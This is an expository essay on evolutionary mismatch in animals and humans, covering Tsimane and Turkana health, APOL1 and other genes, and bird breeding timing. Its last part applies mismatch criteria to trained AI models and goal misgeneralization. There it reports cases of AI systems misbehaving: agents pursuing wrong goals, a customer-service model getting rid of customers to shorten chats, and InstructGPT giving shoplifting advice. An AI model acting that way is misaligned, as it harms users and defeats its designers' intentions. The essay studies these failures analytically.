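Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning animals to environments. *Two Different Mismatches* (Hoogland and Ploeger, 2022) reviews one in which researchers reared female mice in stressful or enriched conditions, then moved half of each group to the opposite environment as adults. The matched mice were more sociable and less anxious than the mismatched ones. In another experiment, rats with no early stress but chronic stress as adults had poorer memory than matched rats.

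Hoogland and Ploeger call the animal evidence strong, and it is the best evidence that matching early and adult environments matters in mammals. But these experiments measured behaviour and memory, not reproduction, and a calm mouse won't necessarily reproduce successfully in a dangerous place. The human evidence they cite is mixed. In one large study, the effects of early and recent adversity added up, with no sign that early adversity had prepared people for later adversity.

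### Disorder without dysfunction

If some people's early development does prepare them for the wrong adult environment, it is unclear whether the result is a disorder. Jerome Wakefield, an influential theorist of psychiatry, defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, where a dysfunction is the inability of some inner mechanism to do what it evolved to do. Garson argues in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View* that a developmental mismatch can be a disorder without any dysfunction.

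Garson's example is a water flea that grows a helmet among predators and then has to live where there are none. The flea is unlucky but not defective, and Garson suggests that some anxiety disorders may be similar. A fetus or child in a threatening environment may develop lasting vigilance, which becomes chronic anxiety in a safe adulthood. He doesn't claim that this is true of any particular disorder. He only has to show that a disorder could arise this way without a malfunction, because Wakefield's definition rules that out.

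Wakefield had already discussed a similar case, in which a boy becomes aggressive in an abusive home and stays aggressive after moving to a kind one. He considered that the boy might have neither a dysfunction nor a disorder, or might have both if the mechanism behind his aggression is meant to prepare him for the wider world and an abusive family has set it wrongly.

Garson thinks the second answer describes the function too remotely. In his view, the mechanism itself detects threat and adjusts aggression to match, and it did that correctly. He and Wakefield have the same disagreement about a gosling that imprints on the wrong animal, which Wakefield calls a dysfunction.

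Wakefield (2021) replied to Garson in *Does Developmental Plasticity Pose a Challenge to the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis?*, and his first answer depends on how people use the word "disorder". He predicted that people will tend to stop calling a condition a disorder once they find that it involves no dysfunction (quoted in Fagerberg, 2023, *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*). Wakefield had earlier cited fever, which doctors stopped classing as a disorder when they learned what it was for. Garson objects that fever is useful to the patient now, whereas a mismatched trait is not, and that researchers who favour mismatch explanations still call the conditions disorders.

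Wakefield's view also has some experimental support. Trainee clinicians were less likely to see a disorder in a badly behaved teenager when the behaviour helped him cope with his present surroundings. But as Garson says, this compares useful behaviour with useless behaviour. An experiment to test their dispute would describe behaviour that was once useful but no longer is.

Garson needs only a possible case to argue against the definition, but explaining a real patient's anxiety requires more. He cites evidence that early stress makes adult anxiety disorders more likely, but that would also be true if developmental constraints caused the anxiety. To support a forecasting explanation, researchers would have to show that vigilance acquired in a dangerous childhood helps adults who still live in danger.

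## Comparing populations and their genes

Researchers can't assign people to a lifetime of herding camels or office work, so most evidence about mismatch in humans comes from populations that already live differently, some of them closer to the conditions in which human bodies evolved. The differences in health between these populations are often very large, but the populations also differ in their genes, medical care and infections, and researchers know some people's ages much more accurately than others'.

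### Stand-ins for the earlier environment

Researchers usually use groups that live mainly by hunting, gathering, herding or small-scale farming as a stand-in for E1. How well this works depends on the trait. The Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon hunt, fish and farm, but they use guns and metal axes and grow rice. The Turkana of north-west Kenya herd livestock, as their ancestors began to do some 5,000 to 8,000 years ago, but they also trade for some maize, tea and sugar. Herding is a good E1 for a gene that spread among herders, but it is a fairly recent change for human arteries, which are far older than herding.

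This may not matter much for heart disease. Lea, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health*, point out that hunter-gatherers don't have healthier hearts, blood sugar or body fat than herders or small-scale farmers. E1 for this trait may therefore be a broad range of diets low in processed food, eaten by very active people.

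### Heart disease among the Tsimane

Kaplan, Thompson and colleagues (2017), in *Coronary atherosclerosis in indigenous South American Tsimane*, used CT scans to look for calcium, a sign of atherosclerosis, in the heart arteries of 705 Tsimane aged 40 or over. A calcium score above 100 means at least a moderate risk of heart disease. They found no calcium in 85 per cent of people, and scores above 100 in only 3 per cent. Among those over 75, 8 per cent had reached 100, compared with about half of Americans of a similar age in a study of 6,814 people. The Tsimane were 24 years behind the Americans in reaching any score above zero, and 28 years behind in reaching 100.

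Calcium builds up with age, so overestimating the ages of older Tsimane would exaggerate the lag. *Testosterone is positively associated with coronary artery calcium* reports that the project checks ages using events of known date, rankings of people born around the same time, family histories and census records. These methods leave some error, but if the estimates were five years too high, the lag would still be 19 years, so age error is unlikely to explain it.

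Medical care could also bias the comparison. Where there are few doctors, people with weak hearts may die young, so the survivors who are scanned would be unusually healthy. But Kaplan and colleagues identified only one possible heart attack among 50 recent adult deaths. Most of the comparison studies also excluded people who already had heart disease, which makes the industrial populations look healthier than they are.

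Infection is harder to account for. At any time, more than two-thirds of Tsimane adults have intestinal worms, and about half of those scanned had high levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. In industrial countries, such inflammation is associated with more heart disease, so one would expect infection to have made Tsimane arteries worse. Some of the same researchers had earlier found hardened arteries in mummies from several ancient populations and suspected that infection had contributed. The Tsimane findings are evidence against that idea, at least where cholesterol is low.

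But infection might also protect arteries. Among the Tsimane, higher levels of some immune markers went with lower calcium scores. If worms, or the body's response to them, help keep arteries clear, some of the heart disease in rich countries comes from losing worms rather than from modern food or inactivity. This would still be a mismatch, since worms were part of E1, but its cause and remedy would be different.

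Genes could also protect the Tsimane. Kaplan and colleagues doubt this because Tsimane cholesterol has been rising. LDL cholesterol, the kind that contributes to atherosclerosis, averaged 1.84 millimoles per litre between 2004 and 2011, then rose by about 0.16 a year to 2.35. The rise coincided with the arrival of small petrol motors, which made it easier to reach the market town by river. Genes don't change that fast, so the Tsimane are evidently not immune to rising cholesterol. The scans can't show whether their arteries would then calcify as quickly as Americans' do.

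The team also could not work out which part of Tsimane life protects the heart. Its best model of risk factors accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in calcium scores, and age and sex alone accounted for 14 of those 19 points. When nearly everyone is lean and active, comparing them with one another reveals little about the effects of leanness and activity. To measure those effects, researchers need to compare people who live very differently but are otherwise similar.

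### One people, three ways of life

Genetic differences are a less likely explanation for differences in health between three groups of Turkana than between the Tsimane and Americans, because the Turkana groups have much the same ancestry. One group still herds and gets 62 per cent of its calories from milk. Another has given up herding but stays in the same remote area, where people make charcoal, weave baskets or keep animals to sell. The third has moved to cities in central Kenya.

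In 2018 and 2019, Lea and colleagues interviewed and examined 1,226 Turkana adults at 44 places. They took ten measurements, including waist, blood pressure, blood glucose and cholesterol, and calculated the share of each person's results that fell beyond the usual clinical cut-offs. They applied the same cut-offs to data from an American health survey.

| Group | Average share of results beyond clinical cut-offs |
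|---|---|
| Turkana herders | 4.02% |
| Rural Turkana who no longer herd | 6.82% |
| Urban Turkana | 13.42% |
| United States adults | 38.84% |

The gap between Turkana herders and Americans is 34.8 percentage points, but differences among the Turkana account for only 9.4 of those points. The rest may come from living in a still more industrial country, from genes, or from both. Sampling probably adds to it too, because the team invited only healthy adults, while the American survey was meant to represent the whole population. A researcher who compared only herders with Americans could miss the possible effects of genes and sampling and attribute the whole gap to way of life.

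The individual measurements mostly fit the pattern. None of the herders was obese, and the body mass index (weight for height) of urban Turkana was almost 10 per cent higher than theirs. Blood glucose and body fat were worse in the city only among women, and nobody has established why. HDL and LDL cholesterol were equally good in all three groups. Diastolic blood pressure didn't fit the pattern. Even rural Turkana averaged higher than Americans, although few had readings high enough to count as hypertensive.

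Lea and colleagues conclude that changing lifestyle has a nonlinear effect, with small departures from the traditional way of life doing little harm until some threshold is crossed. They base this on finding no significant difference between the two rural groups in any of the ten measurements. But the overall score did differ, with rural people who no longer herd 30 per cent of the way from the herders to the city-dwellers. In their regular use of cooking oil, salt and sugar, they were between about 30 and 55 per cent of the way, depending on the item and on sex. A steady worsening would fit these figures nearly as well as a threshold.

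Comparing people within one group doesn't rule out selective migration. People who leave for city jobs may have been healthier or richer to start with, and those who fall ill there may go home. The team measured each person once, so it could not compare migrants' health before and after they moved.

One of its results is harder to explain by migrants' choices, because people don't choose where they are born. People born in densely populated places had larger waists and more body fat as adults, whether they now lived in the city or the countryside. Being born at the 75th percentile of population density rather than the 25th was associated with a 3.3 per cent higher body mass index, compared with 5.7 per cent for living in a city as an adult. Parents do choose where to live, however, and richer parents may have moved to town.

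The same result bears on the idea that early conditions serve as a forecast of adult ones. If a poor rural childhood prepares the body for scarcity, rural-born people who move to the city should fare especially badly. The team found no sign of this, and the effects of early and adult city life were additive. However, the team used the interaction test that Malani and colleagues say cannot represent a benefit of matching early and adult conditions, so the result is weaker evidence against forecasting than it seems.

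### What is it about cities?

Lea and colleagues used a mediation analysis to look for the feature of city life (E2) that harms the heart. They estimated the urban–rural difference in a measure such as waist size, then estimated it again after adjusting for a third variable, such as how often people ate sugar. If the difference shrinks, the third variable may be part of how city life leads to a larger waist.

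Together, the significant variables accounted for 91 per cent of the difference in waist size and 64 per cent of the difference in the overall score, but only 10 per cent of the difference in diastolic blood pressure. Population density and type of job tended to account for more than any food did. A later, much larger study had a similar result. Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026), in *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, compared about 3,700 Turkana with 1,119 Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia. They scored diet, housing, possessions, work and other aspects of life on seven scales used for both peoples, one used only for the Turkana and two used only for the Orang Asli. In both countries, local infrastructure and material wealth predicted health better than diet did.

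Electric light and solid floors are unlikely to harm arteries directly. Watowich and colleagues suggest that the built environment is a proxy for things they did not measure well, such as physical activity, access to shops and how long a community has been part of the market economy. Diet may also look less important than it is because people report it inaccurately, whereas an interviewer can see what a house is made of. Changing a variable that predicts disease well may therefore do little to prevent the disease.

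In *Physical activity and cardiometabolic health across an extreme lifestyle gradient*, which measured movement directly, Orang Asli who took more steps and spent less time inactive had lower body mass index and less diabetes. Some of this association may arise because illness makes people move less. Among the 225 adults in *The effects of lifestyle change on indicators of cardiometabolic health*, a study of the Daasanach, another East African herding people, blood pressure was lower in those who lived further from a market. Similar results among peoples in such different places make it less likely that the Turkana result comes from something peculiar to Turkana migrants.

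### A variant that helps and harms

Lea and colleagues' third criterion for mismatch requires a mechanism. Their ideal genetic evidence would be a variant that spread because it helped people in E1 and that now harms them in E2. People don't choose their variants, so income, diet and medical care are less likely to confound the comparison, provided researchers account for ancestry.

Lea and colleagues' 2023 essay gives the gene *APOL1* as a clear example. The gene codes for a blood protein that kills most kinds of trypanosomes, single-celled parasites spread by tsetse flies, by making holes in them. Two kinds have evolved resistance to the protein and cause sleeping sickness, one in East Africa and the other in West Africa. Two variants of the gene, G1 and G2, alter the part of the protein that the East African parasite blocks. Both variants show signs of strong selection within the last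 10,000 years.

The variants also damage kidneys, mainly in people who inherit two copies, whether two of the same variant or one of each. About 13 per cent of African Americans have two copies. According to *Phenome-wide analysis reveals epistatic associations between APOL1 variants and chronic kidney disease*, G1 makes up 21 per cent of the copies of the gene in African Americans and G2 makes up 13 per cent. In parts of West Africa, G1 makes up as much as 49 per cent and G2 as much as 21 per cent.

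The variants seem to have protected people from sleeping sickness in Africa, and now seem to give their descendants kidney disease in places without the parasite. *APOL1 renal risk variants have contrasting resistance and susceptibility associations* (Cooper, Ilboudo and colleagues, 2017) tested for the protection in Uganda by comparing 184 people who had the East African form of the disease with 180 who did not. Only 3.3 per cent of the patients carried G2, against 14.4 per cent of the others, about a fivefold reduction in the odds of infection. One copy of G2 was enough for this protection, while G1 made no detectable difference.

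In Guinea, where the West African parasite lives, neither variant affected who became infected. But some infected people stay well for years, with no parasites visible in their blood, and the variants had opposite effects on who stayed well. Cooper and colleagues compared 167 patients with 60 of these healthy carriers. G1 was about half as common among the patients as among the carriers, while G2 was more than twice as common.

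| Variant | East African parasite | West African parasite |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | No detectable effect | Infected people more often stay well |
| G2 | Strong protection from infection | Infected people more often fall ill |

"Africa" is therefore too broad an E1 for these variants. G2 would have helped people in Uganda and harmed people in Guinea, so its frequency in West Africa needs further explanation. These associations also come from people alive today and can't show directly what happened thousands of years ago. Laboratory tests support the case for G2, though, because plasma from G2 carriers kills the East African parasite.

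The second half of the story has a more basic problem. Geneticists usually explain *APOL1* by heterozygote advantage, in which one copy of a variant helps and two copies harm. Suppose that people with one copy leave 1 unit of offspring, people with none leave 1 − *s* because of sleeping sickness, and people with two leave 1 − *t* because of kidney disease. Selection then holds the variant at a frequency of

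*q* = *s* / (*s* + *t*)

If *s* is 0.05 and *t* is 0.15, *q* is 0.25, and about 6 per cent of people inherit two copies. On this account those people had diseased kidneys in E1 too. Their illness is more like a chance error of a good rule, because the variant does well on average but some children happen to inherit two copies. When their descendants move away from tsetse flies, *s* falls to zero and they lose the benefit of the variant, but the harm was already present in E1.

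The right diagnosis depends on how often people with two copies get kidney disease in each environment. If the rate at a given age is the same in a Ugandan village and an American city, the kidney disease isn't a mismatch, even though the variants are worse for their carriers overall than they used to be. If the rate is higher in the city, something in E2 is making the variants more dangerous. HIV is a likely example, because the variants promote a kidney disorder in people with HIV, and the virus was not part of the environment in which the variants spread.

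### Fat storage in Samoa

Lea and colleagues also give an example from Samoa, where obesity is common among people who eat a Western diet. Many Samoans carry a variant of the gene *CREBRF* that changes a single amino acid in the protein and shows signs of past selection. In cell cultures, the variant reduces energy use and increases fat storage. In Samoans, it is associated with a 1.3-fold higher risk of obesity.

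This is what the thrifty genotype hypothesis predicts, except that carriers also have a 1.6-fold lower risk of type 2 diabetes, the disease the hypothesis is about. Obesity usually makes diabetes more likely, so a variant that promotes obesity and protects against diabetes is a strange candidate for a thrifty gene that has become harmful. Perhaps the variant directs surplus energy into fat tissue, where it does less damage than in the blood or the liver. If so, carriers might be fatter and healthier in some respects, and it would be unclear whether the variant harms them at all in E2.

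The evidence for a benefit in E1 is also indirect. Cells with the variant store more fat, which could have helped people through shortages, but this doesn't show that it did. Signs of selection indicate that a variant probably spread because it helped its carriers, but not how it helped them. Stronger evidence would come from comparing carriers and non-carriers among people who still have an uncertain food supply.

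### The Turkana genome

Among the Turkana, researchers can look for such a variant while some people still live in something like the environment that favoured it. For *Adaptations to water stress and pastoralism in the Turkana of northwest Kenya* (*Science*, 2025), Lea, Caldas and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 308 Turkana and 59 people from neighbouring groups. They divided the genome into short stretches and calculated three statistics that detect signs of selection in different ways. Some stretches will rank in the top 1 per cent on any one statistic even without selection, so the team kept only those that did so on all three, which lay near eight genes.

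The strongest biological case was for *STC1*, a gene active in the kidney. Mice deprived of water make more of its protein, and the hormone that makes the kidney retain water switches the gene on in human kidney cells. Of 175 Turkana herders whose urine the team tested, 89 per cent were at least slightly dehydrated. In blood samples from 447 Turkana, two variants near *STC1* were associated with levels of urea, a waste product that the kidneys remove, though both associations narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold after correction for multiple tests.

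The team estimates that selection began within about the last 7,000 years, as East Africa grew drier and herding spread, and that it was about as strong as the selection for digesting milk as an adult. The same region of the genome also shows signs of selection in the Daasanach, who live in similar terrain. These are good reasons to think this part of the genome matters for life in a desert.

The team has not, however, identified which variant in the region selection favoured. The variants most strongly linked to selection in the Turkana are also nearly universal outside Africa, including in wet places. The team suggests that they became common there by chance, when a small group of people left Africa. In Live Science's *Unique gene variants in the Turkana people of Kenya*, the geneticist Capra praised the study but cautioned that *STC1* is unlikely to act alone. The team's results support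 this, since they also show signs of weaker selection on many genes that affect metabolism and the kidneys.

The study by Lea and colleagues doesn't establish a mismatch. Kidney markers, including urea, differ between rural herders and city-dwellers, and so does the activity of many genes in the blood. Variants near those genes also show more signs of past selection than variants elsewhere. Lea and colleagues take this to mean that old adaptations are poised to interact with the new environment. But the body makes urea from protein, so city-dwellers' levels could differ simply because they eat less meat and milk. To show a mismatch, the team would have to find that people with the favoured variant do better than others in the desert and worse than others in the city.

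| Gene | Signs of past selection | Evidence of a benefit in E1 | Evidence of harm in E2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *APOL1* | Yes | Protection against sleeping sickness, depending on variant and region | Kidney disease, which may have occurred in E1 too |
| *CREBRF* | Yes | Fat storage in cells | More obesity but less diabetes |
| *STC1* | Yes | Role in saving water | None so far |

### Why clear cases are rare

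In their 2023 essay, Lea and colleagues say that there are only a handful of clear cases of such variants, though one might expect them to be easy to find. One reason is that most common diseases depend on many variants with tiny effects. Another is that researchers often don't know which feature of the environment matters, or can't find enough variation in it. For example, nearly everyone in a rich country eats some processed food, so even an enormous study there includes few people who eat none.

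Detecting a difference between environments also takes more people than detecting an average effect. Suppose researchers divide their participants equally between E1 and E2 and estimate a variant's effect in each half, with a sampling variance of *v*. The average of the two estimates has a variance of *v*/2, but the difference between them has a variance of 2*v*, which is four times as large. Measuring the difference as precisely as the average therefore takes four times as many people. If the difference is also half the size of the average effect, detecting it takes sixteen times as many. A search through a million variants would produce about 50,000 false positives at the ordinary 5 per cent threshold, so geneticists have to use a much stricter one, which requires still more participants.

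The people best placed to provide the comparison live in small societies, where Lea and colleagues think studies could include thousands of people but not hundreds of thousands. They suggest testing fewer genetic variants, chosen because they show signs of selection or have a known effect on disease. One candidate is the *E4* variant of the gene *APOE*, which raises the risk of heart disease and Alzheimer's disease in industrial countries. Where infections are common and obesity is rare, it is associated with less inflammation and may benefit cognition. The researchers also suggest combining many variants into one risk score. This increases statistical power, but most such scores come from people of European ancestry and may work poorly in anyone else.

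Genetic comparisons cannot detect some mismatches, because if selection made a variant universal, there is nobody without it to compare. For example, comparing sailors' genes could not have revealed that scurvy was a mismatch, because none of the sailors could make vitamin C. The shortage of clear genetic cases is therefore weak evidence against mismatch in general, but a better reason to doubt confident claims about particular genes.

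### Birds, caterpillars and the calendar

In wild animals, E1 is sometimes recent enough that people recorded it, as they did for the Dutch great tits that now lay their eggs too late for the caterpillars. This case alone doesn't show that a warming climate has caused the same problem in many other species.

Warming can harm a species in this way only if five conditions hold. Papers published by 2020, 109 of them, reported data on at least one of these conditions, covering 129 kinds of animal in total. For most of these animals, researchers had studied only one or two conditions.

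| What must be true | Animals for which researchers had assessed it, out of 129 |
|---|---|
| The animal relies heavily on a food that is plentiful for only a short season | 125 |
| The timing of the animal and its food is drifting further apart over the years | 88 |
| The drift comes from their different responses to temperature | 37 |
| Poor timing reduces the animal's fitness | 47 |
| Poor timing reduces the size or growth of the population | 10 |

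The figure of 125 overstates the evidence, because in 92 of those cases researchers relied on general knowledge of the species and did not measure how its food varied through the season. Where they provided more evidence, only 15 of 36 animals depended on a brief seasonal peak in food. An animal that can switch to other food may lose little by being late for the peak.

Poor timing isn't always new, either. Breeding slightly after the food peak may have been the best compromise all along, for example if laying earlier means finding the food to produce eggs in colder weather. In that case the gap is part of E1 and there is no mismatch to explain. The evidence for a growing gap is also mixed. Food had shifted to earlier dates faster than the animal had in only 58 of 95 comparisons. Of the 47 animals whose fitness researchers examined, 13 showed no harm from poor timing.

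No single study had tested all five conditions. Combined studies had covered all five for only two species, the great tit and the pied flycatcher, and neither clearly meets them all. Great tits with poor timing raise fewer young, but two long-term studies found no effect on population size, possibly because when fewer chicks fledge, each faces less competition in winter and is more likely to survive it. A population can be mismatched without shrinking, so the lack of a population effect matters more for conservation than for diagnosing mismatch.

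In the Netherlands, flycatcher numbers fell most where caterpillars peaked earliest, which may link mismatch to population decline. But it is unclear how much flycatchers depend on the caterpillar peak, because they normally breed about two weeks later than tits and feed their chicks a wider range of prey. The Dutch populations have also been growing again since 2002.

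## What the criteria correspond to in a trained model

Biologists have to reconstruct an animal's earlier environment from old records, living stand-ins or traces of selection in the genome. An AI model's developers built its earlier environment and can keep a copy, so if the criteria for mismatch apply to models, some of those criteria should be easier to check.

For a trained model, the trait (T) corresponds to a behavioural disposition, such as refusing requests with a certain wording. E1 corresponds to the training distribution, E2 to the setting in which people use the model, and fitness to the training reward. Each kind of evidence that Lloyd and colleagues ask for then has a counterpart in trained models.

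| Evidence for a mismatch in an organism | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| A population that evolved in E1 and now lives in E2 | The same model, with the weights that training gave it, in a new setting |
| A trait that researchers can measure | How often the model behaves in a certain way across many similar inputs |
| Inheritance of the trait | Exact copying, since every copy of the model has the same weights |
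| Selection pressures in E1 and the trait's consequences there | The training data and the reward that the behaviour earned |
| The trait's consequences in E2 and the feature that does the damage | Results in use and the changed feature behind them |
| The mechanism | The computation that leads from the input to the behaviour |

The full translation is an inference from two separate literatures, but several authors have made parts of it. Rational Animations, which makes educational videos, likens the ancestral environment to training and modern life to use after training. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015) go further in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, arguing that the same underlying mechanism produces both development too closely fitted to past environments and overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data and does badly on anything else. *Evolutionary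 Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026) makes the comparison in the other direction, using simulated agents in unfamiliar environments to study human mental disorders.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the analogy and objects to treating fitness as a goal that evolution set for humans. It argues that developers can select for the same property throughout training, so if the analogy holds at all, models should be more likely to do what training selected them to do. This objection matters for forecasts about AI but much less for diagnosis, where the training reward only has to explain why training kept a disposition. Cofnas, following the philosopher Millikan, provides a link between the two fields: when an animal repeats a behaviour because it brought a reward, the function of that behaviour is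 to obtain the reward.

Modern humans are also a poor analogy for a deployed model. Selection shaped their genomes long ago, but each person learns in the modern world, whereas a deployed model's weights are usually fixed. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a road is a closer parallel, because it doesn't use experience with modern roads to learn where to lay.

### Capable pursuit of the wrong goal

The nearest thing to mismatch in machine learning is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes this in agents that learn by trial and reward. One agent was trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent ran past it to the end. In a capability failure, by contrast,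 the agent does nothing sensible in the new setting.

To say precisely when an agent is pursuing a goal, they compare two explanations of its trajectory *τ*, the record of what it did. Either an agent was trying to maximise some reward *R*, or a device *d* was following a fixed policy that nobody had optimised for anything. Each explanation gets an average probability:

*p*_agent(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*), summed over rewards

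*p*_device(*τ*) = Σ *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*), summed over devices

Here *η* is how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and *p*_agent is greater than *p*_device on average.

Suppose a system takes ten steps around obstacles to a wall, with four directions to choose from at each step. A device that moves at random would take that path about once in a million tries. If an agent heading for the wall would take it one time in ten, and that goal had a prior plausibility of 1 in 100, *p*_agent is at least 1 in 1,000. The agent explanation then makes the path about a thousand times as probable as random movement does, though a fairer comparison would include more sophisticated devices.

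Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not later. Such a proxy closely resembles a biological cue that no longer predicts what it used to.

### Could the model have done better?

Their definition doesn't ask whether the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that condition. On their definition, three things must be true in the test setting:

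- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires
- its behaviour does not achieve that goal
- its behaviour does achieve some other goal that it also achieved in training

By this definition, a model is capable of a task if a better prompt or a little extra training lets it learn the task quickly compared with learning it from scratch. The model doesn't need to represent a goal internally.

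In one of their examples, an assistant learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to learn 1, −5 and 2. The first three flights below are a list from its training, and the last two are an invented new list.

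| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Training: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Training: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Training: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

In training, both sets of weights pick the non-stop flight. On the new list, where every flight is non-stop, the assistant picks the expensive night flight, which Alice likes least. It could have picked the right one, because changing three numbers is enough to make it do so. This is a mismatch because the assistant's preference for expensive night flights did no harm as long as the number of stops decided the choice.

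Now suppose Alice wants the trip with the fewest daytime flights. No choice of weights would help, because the assistant doesn't record how many flights are in the daytime. It would still pick expensive non-stop flights as consistently as before, so a definition that required only goal-directed behaviour and a bad result would count this as goal misgeneralization too. Under the added condition, it is a capability failure, and fixing it requires a new feature.

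Testing whether the model could have succeeded serves the same purpose as giving an organ its fuel and proper signal to see whether it performs its function. The test is less conclusive for a model, because air doesn't teach a lung to breathe, but extra training may teach a model a skill it lacked, so the comparison with learning from scratch matters. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

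*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) shows why a wrong diagnosis could be dangerous. If a system plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them, better predictions would probably reduce its capability failures. But if the scoring is biased, better predictions could make things worse, because the system would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

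### Wrong signals and missing fuel

Goal misgeneralization often resembles a signal failure, such as a gosling imprinting on a fox. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot, and kept following the bot when it visited them in the wrong order. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the hypothetical case of a driving assistant trained where traffic jams happen only by day. The assistant may learn to rely on daylight to predict jams, and then miss the ones at night.

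Some capability failures correspond to a fuel failure, such as lungs without air. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Its skills returned when the view was upright again, because the agent itself hadn't changed. But a model that never learned Welsh can't answer in Welsh whatever input it gets. Training never gave it the ability, so it is neither short of fuel nor broken. The closest equivalent to a biological malfunction is a model that fails even at the tasks in its training data.

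The comparison is also imperfect because a neural network isn't divided into a part that holds the goal and parts that hold the skills, whereas a heart is a separate organ with its own function. Langosco and colleagues think the distinction between goals and capabilities is clearest in reinforcement learning, where capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to the reward.

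Failures of goals and failures of capability can overlap. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by imagining situations to aim for. In one test world, an agent that has picked up a sword can never put it down, yet it may still aim for a situation in which it has no sword. The target is bad because the agent misjudged what it could reach, which is a failure of capability. Zhao calls the split between goals and capabilities a sensible description of behaviour, but points out that teaching agents to reject impossible targets reduces both kinds of failure.

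### Two yardsticks

A model's dispositions can be judged against both the training reward and what its designers wanted. Shah and colleagues, borrowing from earlier work, distinguish the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, the design objective, which they build into training, and the revealed objective, which best describes the model's behaviour. If the design objective differs from the ideal one, the specification is at fault. If the model is capable of following the design objective but its revealed objective differs, the result is goal misgeneralization.

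A behaviour that earned high reward in training, although the designers never wanted it, is not a mismatch, because it was harmful from the start and restoring the training environment would not remove the harm. A researcher who measured only reward in training and only harm to users afterwards would wrongly infer a decline, just as a biologist would who measured fitness in E1 and distress in E2. To avoid this error, the researcher has to measure both reward and harm in both settings.

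| In training | In use | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High reward, and the designers approve | Low reward, though the model could do what they want | Mismatch |
| High reward, and the designers approve | Low reward, because the model lacks a skill it needs there | Capability failure |
| High reward, but the designers disapprove | Still harmful | Fault of specification |
| High reward on average, with occasional errors | The same errors at the same rate | Chance error of a good rule |

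Some specification faults stay hidden until E2. Suppose developers reward a customer-service model for short conversations. In training, conversations are short when the model has solved the customer's problem. In use, the model also shortens them by telling people to call someone else. The harm is new, but performance measured by the training reward has not declined, because that reward would have been just as high for getting rid of customers. The developers need to change the reward, and more varied training with the old one might make the problem worse.

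Applying the criteria requires knowing what training rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training had included few harmful questions, so giving an informative answer had always worked. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of the model's developers guessed that raters had disagreed. Shah and colleagues therefore list this behavior only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization.

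### Several earlier environments

Developers can record every training example and reward, then rerun the training with one thing changed, which biologists can't do with human evolution. Developers can also put identical copies of a finished model into E1 and E2, which avoids the problem that an animal develops only once. Using a model normally doesn't change its weights, so it doesn't suffer the lasting damage that can make a restoration test fail in animals. Outside researchers often lack the training records and can then do much less.

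Even a complete record doesn't show which feature of E1 mattered. Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions stay fixed during training without anyone noticing. In their hypothetical example, an assistant learns to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, and it keeps booking restaurants after she has come to prefer video calls. The absence of a pandemic was a condition of its training, but nobody would have thought to list it.

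E1 and E2 are harder to separate if a model keeps learning during use. Ngo and colleagues assume separate training and deployment phases for simplicity. One of Shah and colleagues' experiments had no such separation. An agent learned to chop trees and became so good at it that it destroyed the forest its reward depended on, creating the new environment through its own success.

A bigger complication is that a language model is usually trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text in a huge collection of documents. In later stages, developers adjust it on a narrower set of tasks, often with rewards based on human ratings. Each stage has its own data and score, and so its own E1. Griffiths and Bourrat similarly separate evolutionary mismatch from developmental and physiological mismatch. However, later training changes the same weights as pretraining did, while development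 leaves an animal's inherited genes in place.

A claim of mismatch therefore has to specify the training stage. GPT-3, the model OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, responded to the question about stealing with more questions, such as how to get away with murder. That is reasonable if the task is to predict what comes next in a document. Only InstructGPT gave the advice, so the relevant E1 for this behaviour is probably the later training, although one exchange is weak evidence.

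A disposition may also survive a training stage that did nothing to favour it, like fearlessness in island birds. *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "slack" to mean the room that training leaves for performance below the best possible, and tentatively suggests that pretraining leaves less slack than later reinforcement learning. If so, finding a disposition in a finished model is weak evidence that the last stage rewarded it.

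### When a wrong goal looks like incompetence

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, objects that goal misgeneralization is often hard to distinguish from capability failure, because a wrong goal can make a system incompetent. Her example is a program for spotting skin cancer that was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Such a program may do well on its training images but will do badly at finding cancer in more varied ones. Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, made the same general point in an interview that Hadshar quotes.

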